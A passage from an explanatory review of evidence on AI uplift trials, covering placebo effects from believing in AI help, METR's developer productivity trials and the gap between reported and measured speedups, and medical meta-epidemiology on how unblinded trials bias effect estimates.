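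When the researchers revealed the deception, 27 of the 64 people in the final sample said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had partly believed in it, and 10 said they had not. The effect was about the same whatever people said. Kloft and colleagues take this as a sign that it is robust, but an effect of belief ought to be weaker in people who don't believe. Some participants may have believed in the AI and later denied it, or the effect may have had nothing to do with belief.

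In an Aalto University press release about the experiment, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, co-author Robin Welsch concluded that many studies in the field "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". He may well be right about studies that ask people how helpful a system was. But a speed gain of about 1%, even if real, couldn't explain much of a large measured uplift.

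### A mouse with nothing added

"AI washing", or marketing a product as AI when the AI does little or nothing, can greatly raise people's expectations while leaving their performance about the same. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning found this in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), for which they asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes with an ordinary office mouse, 675 times each.

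The students did one round with the plain mouse. In another, they read in a pop-up that machine learning would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the remaining round, they rested their left hand on a sensor that supposedly tuned the mouse to their pulse and sweat. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the system look real. No student suspected deception, even when an interviewer asked about it directly.

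| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |

Neither throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, nor the error rate differed significantly between the rounds. Ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either, although students in interviews described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster. Unlike in the word puzzles, people who expected more did not perform better.

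The team chose its sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one. Throughput with the "biosensor" was about 1% higher than with the plain mouse, and Kloft's participants were about 1% faster with their sham. The two results may therefore be consistent, even though only one paper reports an effect.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier claim that people respond favourably to social media settings that do nothing, and found a much smaller effect than the original one. The study concerned feeds rather than help with a task, but it is a reason to be careful with any single positive result in this field.

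### Bad publicity doesn't remove the expectation

Kloft and colleagues set out to study the opposite of a placebo effect, in which low expectations make performance worse. They told 31 of their laboratory participants that the system was cutting-edge and reliable, and had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and risky, and had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the system, and which description they were given had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy.

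The paper uses this result to answer the objection that participants were only doing what the researchers seemed to want. Participants who read the negative description and wanted to please the researchers should have done worse with the AI. This is evidence against a simple version of demand characteristics, though participants may still have assumed that anyone testing an AI hopes it will work.

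The wording may have affected expectations. On a seven-point scale, people who read the negative description rated their performance with the AI about half a point lower, with a 95% interval from one point lower to slightly higher. With 64 participants, the experiment was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none.

An online follow-up tested the negative description on 90 people. All of them answered questions about it, but only 46 had to answer correctly before they could continue. The other 44 could continue whatever they answered.

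| Expectation after reading the negative description | Correct answers not required | Correct answers required |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with AI (4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed with AI (50 is neutral) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers with AI, out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

Ensuring that participants understood the warning lowered their expectations, but they still expected to be faster and to perform better overall. Only the expected number of correct answers fell to a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from neutral. Nobody in the follow-up did the letter task, so it supports the finding about expectations but provides no evidence about the difference of a few milliseconds. It also had no group that read a neutral description, so it can't show how far the warning lowered expectations from their usual level.

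Participants' explanations suggest that they relied on what they already thought about AI. One wrote that AI models improve performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Others assumed that a program designed for a task must be good at it. In 91 of 180 explanations, participants expressed trust in AI or described it as a helper, and they expected it to hinder them in only 13.

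A cautious sentence in an uplift trial's consent form therefore won't make expectations equal across arms. Participants may skim it, and those who understand it may still expect the AI to help. Even if the warning worked perfectly in the AI arm, expectations could differ between arms, because control participants have their own view of how much the AI would have helped them. When researchers have to disclose the AI, Kloft and colleagues recommend telling participants plainly about its limitations. That is sensible, but their results suggest that researchers should then ask participants what they expect instead of assuming the warning worked.

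### Belief can change what people attempt

Belief may also change people's choices without making them better at the task. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted 30 people with equipment that records electrical activity in the brain. They told participants that it would also play an inaudible sound to sharpen their thinking during one of two rounds, but it never played any sound.

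Participants then turned over cards, knowing that some would win them points and others would lose them points. They saw the cards briefly before the computer shuffled them, so a sharper mind might have kept track of the good ones, but the researchers had rigged the game. Villa and colleagues report that participants took more risks under the sham when it had raised their expectations. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person's expectations rose, so this finding needs the same caution as the correlation in the word puzzles.

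More risk-taking could make results more varied without changing the average. In the memo trial, some students who trust their chatbot might try an unusual argument and succeed, while others try one and fail. A researcher who compared only average marks would miss this wider spread. It would matter a great deal in a study of misuse, where a few successes may be more important than the average result.

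Scientific American described a study, co-authored by Pat Pataranutaporn of the M.I.T. Media Lab, in which everyone used the same chatbot but the researchers led them to expect different things of it. People who expected a caring AI reported a better experience than people who thought it had bad intentions. The reported result concerns experience, not task performance. However, expectations could also change the chatbot's answers, because users who expect more may write different questions. A sham that runs silently in the background can't reproduce this effect.

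### What carries over to trials with real tools

These experiments can't be used to correct the results of uplift trials, mainly because participants couldn't converse with the AI. The experiments therefore don't measure how belief interacts with a tool that works. In the word-puzzle experiment, nobody could ask the AI a follow-up question, hand it part of the work or skip a check because the AI had already done one. Subtracting the sham's effect from a measured uplift would still leave whatever confident users gained, or careless ones lost, by using the real system differently.

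The tasks also gave people little opportunity to try harder. Participants who saw a letter for a twentieth of a second could concentrate, but they couldn't spend another hour on it. The Tanzanian farmers had a whole season to act on their beliefs, and some of them planted on smaller plots. Finding almost no effect in a 17-minute letter task therefore doesn't show that belief will have almost no effect on a week of programming or laboratory work.

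Most of the experiments also lacked disappointed controls, because every participant worked both with and without the supposed AI. The exception is the first word-puzzle experiment, where the controls knew that other people were getting help but scored about as well as those people did. This is only weak evidence against resentful demoralization, because the controls had missed out on very little, and Kosch and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved almost no puzzles, some of whom may have given up.

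The effect could be larger or smaller in skilled participants. A professional programmer knows roughly how long a job normally takes and may have used the same AI tool for months, so a researcher's description probably matters less to her than to someone recruited on Prolific. But familiarity doesn't necessarily keep expectations realistic. The students in von Felten's study had surely used a computer mouse before, yet their expectations still rose by about two points on a seven-point scale.

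The influence of financial incentives is also hard to predict. Kosch and colleagues paid participants for taking part but did not reward careful answers, and they say they don't know whether incentives would strengthen or weaken the effect of belief. If a large prize makes everyone work as hard as they can, belief can add little effort. On the other hand, the argument from *Selective trials* in the previous section implies that people work harder when they think the effort will help them succeed. A prize would then give a participant who believes in her assistant more reason to keep going, but it may do nothing for one who thinks she has no chance.

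Over a long trial, participants also learn how useful the tool is. In Kloft's experiment, people rated their expected speed with the AI at 62 on a scale where 50 is neutral, and by the end they rated their actual speed at 55. Expectations also fell in both word-puzzle experiments, but by similar amounts with and without the supposed AI, so participants may have been learning mainly that the puzzles were hard. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a belief in AI eventually disappears or turns into distrust, which Kosch and colleagues list as an open question.

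A real tool gives people much more to learn from than a sham does. If the chatbot solves a law student's first problem, she will probably trust it more with the next one. If it invents a court case, she may stop using it, and high expectations that raised the estimated uplift in the first hour could lower it for the rest of the trial. By then, her belief partly results from what the chatbot did, so researchers can't treat it as a bias she brought to the trial. Early expectations can still have a lasting effect, because a student who expects nothing from the chatbot may close it after ten minutes and never find out what it can do.

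## Why do people report more benefit from AI than is measured?

People can use an AI tool at work for weeks and still misjudge whether it saves them time. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers concluded that AI had made them faster, although on average their work took longer with it.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their own project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

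Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because METR randomized tasks rather than developers, every developer worked under both conditions. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

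After the last task, METR asked each developer in an exit survey how much AI had sped up or slowed down their work. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant half as fast and 1 meant no change. METR also asked outside experts to forecast the result. The table applies all these figures to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 61 |
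| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 |
| Measured | 19% longer | 119 |

The 95% interval for the measured change runs from 2% to 39% longer, so a task that would otherwise take 100 minutes would take 102 to 139 minutes. The economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered them up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate forecast. No machine learning expert predicted a slowdown, but the most pessimistic economist predicted that tasks would take 82% longer.

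The 19% is not a simple comparison of averages, which would have given 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the model

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means that β is about 0.17. The adjustment is fair because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip. Other ways of analysing the data gave similar results, and three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

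The model assumes that AI has the same effect on every developer, so the interval mainly reflects how much tasks vary. It reflects less of the uncertainty about how the result would have changed with a different group of 16 developers.

### How the developers recorded their time

The developers timed their own work on each task and reported the active minutes before they submitted the code for review, plus any minutes they then spent on changes the reviewer wanted. This made them the outcome assessors, and they knew whether each task allowed AI.

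A log of this kind is still much better evidence than the exit survey. The developer only had to write down a duration, and METR made the comparison. But people round their times, and they have to decide whether five minutes spent waiting for the AI count as active work. Someone who believes that AI saves time may round down or leave out the waiting when they have used it.

Becker and colleagues checked the developers' logs against screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' logs. The check doesn't rely on anyone's memory, though it isn't completely independent, since developers made the recordings themselves. Any bias in the logs would also probably hide a slowdown rather than create one, because developers who thought AI was helping would tend to log too little time for the tasks that used it.

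Knowing the condition could also have changed the work itself. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy. Nobody reported doing this, but METR couldn't rule it out. Several developers said that being in an experiment had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Those who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, had a somewhat larger slowdown than those who used it normally, though Becker and colleagues don't consider the difference clear.

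### The follow-up with newer tools

The slowdown is a finding about the tools of early 2025. Most of the tasks date from February and March of that year, before programmers widely used agents, which are AI systems that carry out a job of many steps on their own. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

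| | Change in time with AI | Interval | Minutes for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 82 |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 96 |

Both intervals are consistent with no change. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because developers' enthusiasm for AI affected who took part and what they worked on.

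More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some developers. METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Because developers withheld these tasks before random assignment, the two conditions remain balanced, but the estimate excludes the tasks on which AI would have helped most. A reanalysis of METR's data fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's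 late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI overall, but 12% less when the developer had predicted a large saving.

Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they do unbalance the conditions. Some developers were less likely to finish a task after learning they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the long, tedious ones, the average time without AI is too low, and AI looks less useful than it is.

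Timing the work had become harder too. A developer may work on something unrelated while an agent does a job. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends ten of them checking its work, the developer could log either figure. Some developers told METR that they found it difficult to report their time when working this way. The screen recordings that supported the first trial's logs would be less useful, since one recording could show several tasks at once.

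### Do people always overestimate the benefit?

In at least one trial, participants reported less benefit than the researchers measured. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork to build a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their productivity gain at about 35%.

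The developers' estimate of a 35% gain may have been right, since the 95% interval for the measured time saving runs from 21% to 89%. If they meant 35% more output per hour, that would be 26% less time, which is also inside the interval. The safest reading is that they recognized a large benefit and didn't exaggerate it.

The gains developers reported in these two trials (20% and 35%) are much closer together than the measured effects (a 19% slowdown and a 56% speedup). People would produce this pattern if they started from a general idea of how much AI helps and adjusted it only slightly for their own experience. They would then overestimate the benefit of a poor tool and underestimate that of a very good one. Two trials with different tools, tasks and participants can't establish this explanation, but they rule out a fixed correction, such as subtracting 39 percentage points from every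 reported gain.

Across the wider literature, results vary with the method of measurement. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found more positive results than neutral and negative ones. Positive results were most dominant where researchers asked about people's perceptions. Objective measurements and results backed by statistical tests were neutral or negative considerably more often. The review compares different studies, so some of the difference may come from their tools and tasks.

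According to the review, questionnaires can also miss harm. If an item reads "AI makes me more productive", a person whom AI has slowed down can only disagree, and a researcher may record that as no benefit rather than harm.

Reported and measured effects can also differ because they concern different people. A programmer can be right that she writes code faster but not notice that her colleagues spend longer checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 comparison of a survey by the research programme DORA with activity records from the software company Faros AI. Most individuals felt that AI had boosted their work, but the records showed a steep rise in the time needed to review proposed code changes. In a Faros panel of 22,000 developers, individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times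 faster. Nobody randomized access to AI in this panel, so other changes at these companies may be partly responsible.

### Belief can fall with use

Using AI sometimes makes people more sceptical of its benefits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed novices during an eight-week laboratory trial that compared access to AI and the internet with internet access alone. Between week 2 and week 8, AI users became less convinced that the AI was helping them, while control participants became more convinced that it would have helped.

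Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limitations of the AI, because both arms reported similar effort and frustration. This interpretation is reasonable, but the paper's text describes the survey measure as belief in the AI's helpfulness, while the caption of the relevant chart describes it as participants' estimates of their own confidence, speed and number of attempts. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size.

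The result suggests that expectations don't necessarily fade during a trial. Participants in the AI arm can learn from using the tool, but the controls can only imagine what it is like or rely on what they hear. By the last week, the controls may feel they are missing out more than they felt at the start. That could lead to resentful demoralization, but the survey measured only belief, so it can't show that anyone worked less.

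METR's developers changed their minds much less, from forecasting a 24% time saving to estimating 20% afterward. One possible reason is that 93% of them had already used AI chatbots and had settled opinions. Another is that a failed experiment is obvious to the person who ran it, while a programmer who finishes a task in 119 minutes can't see how long it would have taken without AI.

### Weighing the explanations

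A programmer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken under the other condition. METR's developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but the tasks varied too much for a developer to judge the effect by comparing them. By a rough calculation, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 for β. With 136 tasks in one condition and 110 in the other, the logarithm of a task's time therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.6 after adjustment for the forecast, so a task could easily take nearly twice as long as expected, or little more than half as long. The average developer completed about 15 tasks. Even if he remembered them all perfectly, he could only have placed the effect of AI somewhere between 36% less time and 120% more. METR could detect the slowdown only by pooling everyone's tasks, and even then the interval came close to zero.

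This explains why developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they believed in a speedup. If they had been guessing, some would have guessed too high and others too low. Their prior expectations best explain the direction of the error. Their estimate afterwards was close to their forecast, and outside experts who did none of the work were even more optimistic. The second word-puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues also supports this, because its participants reported a benefit from an AI that didn't exist.

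Work with AI may also feel easier. One developer in METR's trial said that it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers who were allowed AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. Waiting may not feel like work. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed was the only reason. Less tiring work is a real benefit, but reporting it as time saved is an error.

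People can distinguish their satisfaction with an AI tool from the time they think it saves, at least when the question is specific. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers, of whom 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said that it saved them less than an hour. These are all self-reports, so they can't show whether the engineers judged the time correctly, but they do show that satisfaction is a poor measure of even the time users think they saved. Specific questions don't guarantee accurate answers, since the exit survey in METR's trial asked about time and developers still got the direction of the effect wrong.

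People may also remember the times AI worked very well and forget the others. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a study of Copilot users at GitHub, in which perceived productivity correlated most strongly with the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. This fits the explanation, because accepted code stays on the screen while rejected suggestions disappear. However, programmers who accept more suggestions may simply be getting more help. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and one reported wasting at least an hour on AI-written changes before discarding them all, so they did notice some failures. It is unknown whether they had forgotten these failures by the exit survey, because METR asked them to record time and effort after each task but not how much time AI had saved.

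A wish to please the researchers probably contributed little. METR asked for developers' names in the exit survey and explained in its recruitment material that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, so developers could have guessed that a large speedup would interest METR. But the outside experts, who had no such relationship with METR and stood to earn money by being accurate, made forecasts that were further from the truth. The motive could be stronger when a company asks its employees about its own product.

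People may have something other than speed in mind when they report a benefit from AI, so some of the gap may not be an error. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. The answers can differ when AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The time saved is large, but the dashboard may have little value, since she would never have spent days on it. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, the workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, which measurements of completion time can't confirm or refute.

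Something similar could have happened within METR's 2025 tasks if developers used AI to do a more thorough job. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

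### What follows from the gap

An employer relying on the exit survey would have concluded that AI had cut the time these developers needed by a fifth, when it had increased it by about as much. This is strong evidence that self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring how much a tool helps.

Developers were better at ranking tasks than at judging whether AI helped overall. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

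The gap between reported and measured benefit doesn't show that expectations changed performance, because the measured effect in any open trial already includes whatever belief did to the work. Suppose the tool alone would have lengthened a 100-minute task to 110 minutes, and misplaced trust added 9 more because developers kept trying prompts that weren't working. Or suppose the tool alone would have lengthened it to 125 minutes, and enthusiasm saved 6. The measured time is 119 minutes either way. If developers then estimate 80 minutes, the gap is 39 minutes in both cases, even though belief slowed the work in the first and sped it up in the second.

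Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. They reason that developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so they presumably continued because they thought it was helping. This is plausible, but the study's evidence is only that developers were optimistic, and it doesn't show that the more optimistic ones lost more time. If optimism had been the main cause, the slowdown might have been largest on the tasks where developers expected the most help from AI, but those tasks had no slowdown. Developers probably expected the most help where AI was most useful, though, so this doesn't rule out optimism as the main cause. To separate the effect of optimism from the usefulness of AI, researchers would have to randomize expectations while everyone used the same tool, but METR randomized only access to AI.

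## How much do medical trials without blinding exaggerate effects?

Researchers have tested many medical treatments in both blinded and open trials. Since the 1990s, methodologists have used these trials to estimate how much results shift, on average, when people know which arm they are in. Nobody can make the same comparison for a chatbot, because blinded chatbot trials don't exist.

### Comparing trials of the same question

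Meta-epidemiology, the study of how trial methods affect results, compares blinded and open trials within meta-analyses, each of which combines trials that asked the same clinical question. Comparing all blinded trials with all open ones would be misleading, because drug trials are easier to blind than trials of surgery or psychotherapy and the two groups would therefore contain different treatments.

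For each meta-analysis, the researchers calculate the difference in effect between blinded and unblinded trials, then average these differences across many meta-analyses. A meta-analysis in which all or none of the trials were blinded does not contribute to the average.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers usually express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in the treated arm by the odds in the control arm. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is then

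ROR = odds ratio in unblinded trials ÷ odds ratio in blinded trials

Researchers normally arrange the figures so that an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helps. An ROR below 1 therefore means unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit, and an ROR above 1 means they understate it.

We can calculate an ROR from the invented success rates used earlier by counting failures. In the open trial, 39% of the AI arm and 60% of the controls fail, so the odds ratio is (39/61) ÷ (60/40) = 0.426. In a trial with a perfect sham AI, 54% of the controls fail, so the odds ratio is (39/61) ÷ (54/46) = 0.545. The ROR is 0.426 ÷ 0.545 = 0.78, and the uplift is 21 percentage points in the open trial and 15 in the blinded one. With an ROR of 0.87, which is closer to the typical medical finding, the uplift would be 21 points in the open trial and about 18 in a blinded one.

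For outcomes measured on a scale, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, then take the difference between trials with and without blinding. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, multiply this difference by π/√3, or about 1.81, to get the logarithm of the ROR. An ROR of 0.87 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations. If marks in the memo trial had a standard deviation of 12 points, that would be about 1 point of the 7-point uplift.

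### From Schulz to ROBES

According to Page and colleagues, the landmark 1995 study by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues found that trials without double blinding or with inadequate allocation concealment gave more favourable estimates of treatment effects. Wood and colleagues (2008) reanalysed 1,346 trials from 146 meta-analyses. *Meta-epidemiology*, an introduction to the field, reports that they found exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes when trials lacked these safeguards.

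A larger project, BRANDO (2012), combined the data from seven earlier studies. Wood's team had already pooled three of these, including Schulz's, so the results from Schulz, Wood and BRANDO are not fully independent.

Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) then examined a new collection of 2,443 trials in the ROBES study, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*. They took the trials from the library of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and used the reviewers' own judgements of whether each trial had a blinding problem. The table gives RORs, with 95% intervals, adjusted for other flaws in the trials' methods.

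| Outcome | BRANDO | ROBES |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.86 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| Death from any cause | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.03) |
| Other objective outcomes | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.12) |
| Subjective outcomes | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |

Both studies found that trials without blinding exaggerated the odds ratio by a little over 10% on average. BRANDO fits the expectation that blinding matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain, which an assessor can misjudge more easily than a death. ROBES fits it less well, because its ROR before adjustment was 0.83 for both deaths and subjective outcomes.

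Doctors who knew the assignments may have given the two arms different care, which can change how many patients die. Alternatively, trials without blinding may also have tended to be worse in other ways that the adjustment only partly accounted for. The ROBES data can't distinguish these explanations.

### MetaBLIND

Most of this work classified trials by whether they were "double-blind", which doesn't show whose knowledge of the treatment affected the results. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues classified the blinding of patients, care providers and outcome assessors separately. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 Cochrane meta-analyses. When a report was unclear about blinding, they often emailed the trial's authors.

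| Who was not blinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by the patients | 18 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Care providers | Their own decisions, such as readmission | 29 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Care providers | Reported by blinded patients or observers | 13 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
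| Outcome assessors | Subjective judgements | 46 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the five comparisons showed a clear average difference. Among outcomes judged by assessors, the ROR was 0.94 for the least subjective and 1.10 for the most subjective, the reverse of what one would expect if bias grew with subjectivity, though the intervals were wide. Moustgaard and colleagues write that the results surprised them. They recommend that trialists continue to use blinding where they can, at least until someone repeats the study.

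The second row is the nearest medical equivalent of an AI trial with blinded graders, because patients know their treatment but the person recording the outcome does not. Its ROR of 0.98 is close to 1, the value for no average exaggeration, but it comes from only 95 trials. In the memo trial, with the same standard deviation of 12 points, the interval would run from an uplift about 2.5 points too high to one about 2 points too low. MetaBLIND therefore had too little data to show whether participants' knowledge of their treatment biases results.

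### Pooling the studies

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, gathered 47 studies of this question, including MetaBLIND. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the pooled ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) when patients were not blinded and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) when outcome assessors were not. It was 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) when neither patients nor care providers were blinded.

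Most of the studies behind these figures had not adjusted for other flaws, so the figures are weaker evidence against MetaBLIND than they appear. Only the comparison for patients and care providers together had several adjusted studies, and its adjusted ROR was closer to 1, at 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02). For patients alone and for assessors alone, the adjusted evidence came from one study each, with the same numbers of trials as MetaBLIND. The pooled estimates that most clearly show exaggeration are therefore also the most open to confounding. Pitre and colleagues rated the certainty of all these estimates as low or very low.

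AI trials often measure outcomes on a scale, such as marks or minutes, and the review is less helpful for these. According to its abstract, trials may overestimate benefits on such outcomes when patients and care providers are not blinded, but its results section says the estimates may not differ from those of blinded trials.

*Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence, from 540 trials of oral health treatments. Effects were 0.12 standard deviations larger without adequate patient blinding (0.00 to 0.23), and 0.06 larger without assessor blinding (−0.06 to 0.18). When neither patients nor assessors were blinded, the difference was 0.19. Patients' knowledge may have mattered more than assessors', but the intervals overlap too much to tell.

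Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied side effects rather than benefits in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*. They compared only trials that used the same formulation, daily dose and type of control. When participants weren't blinded, the ROR was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88), so drugs looked safer in open trials. Blinding the outcome assessors made no difference (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07).

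This is the opposite of what one might expect, since people who know they are taking a drug can blame it for headaches it didn't cause. The participant figure is based on only 26 unblinded trials, which were mostly older and larger than the 56 blinded ones. It was also about the same for objective and subjective harms, so exaggerated complaints can't fully explain it.

### Randomizing people to a blind or an open trial

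A stronger method is to randomly assign patients to a blinded or an open version of the same trial, as Bulte and colleagues did with the Tanzanian farmers. Apart from blinding, any differences between the two versions are then due to chance. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 such trials, mainly of complementary medicine. When patients reported their own outcomes, the open versions exaggerated the effect by 0.56 standard deviations. In the memo trial, an error of that size would be 6.7 points, nearly the whole uplift.

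Page and colleagues also report that the exaggeration in that review was much larger in acupuncture trials (0.63 standard deviations) than in the rest (0.17), and that the review found no association between lack of blinding and effect size for objective outcomes. People who had hoped for acupuncture and knew they received nothing may have felt worse, or they may only have rated the same pain as worse, and self-reported outcomes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

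Trials that randomly assign people to a blind or an open version are rare, and random assignment doesn't always keep the two groups comparable. In Estonia, researchers assigned 4,170 women to a blind or an open trial of hormone therapy and told them which one before they decided whether to join (Veerus, Fischer and colleagues, 2012, *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel*). The open trial recruited 1,001 women and the blind one 777. Women who were willing to risk an unidentified placebo may have differed from those who weren't.

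### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to. MetaBLIND's interval for patients reporting their own outcomes, 0.61 to 1.34, includes both the 0.85 that Pitre's team found for patient blinding and the 0.88 from ROBES. Counting significant results makes the disagreement look worse. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 meta-epidemiological studies, reports that 5 of 15 studies found significantly larger effects without double blinding for binary outcomes, and 4 of 5 did for subjective outcomes. A small study can easily miss a modest bias, so the other ten studies of binary outcomes shouldn't be counted as finding no bias.

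Even studies that start with thousands of trials end up with few meta-analyses they can use to measure the effect of blinding. Only 144 of the 228 meta-analyses in ROBES contained trials both with and without a blinding problem. MetaBLIND also separated its comparisons by role and type of outcome, which left between 13 and 46 meta-analyses for each.

Confounding is harder to deal with. Nobody randomly assigned these trials to use blinding, and researchers who use it tend to take other precautions too. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Trials that blinded patients had 75 times the odds of blinding assessors, which makes it very difficult to isolate the effect of either practice.

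Such confounding would usually make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, but it can also hide a bias. Open trials are more often pragmatic, meaning that they admit a wide range of patients and do little to make them follow the treatment, which tends to shrink the effect. If knowledge of the treatment enlarges the effect again, open trials may produce the same result as blinded ones, with an ROR close to 1.

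Misclassification also pushes the ROR towards 1. Moustgaard and colleagues counted patients, care providers and assessors as blinded in any placebo-controlled drug trial described as "double blind", unless the report stated otherwise. They planned to repeat the analysis using only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few. Side effects may also have revealed the treatment in some trials that began blinded. In the dental study, a trial whose patients knew their treatment could still count as adequately blinded if the people rating its quality thought this was unlikely to affect the outcome.

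### An average of zero can hide large biases

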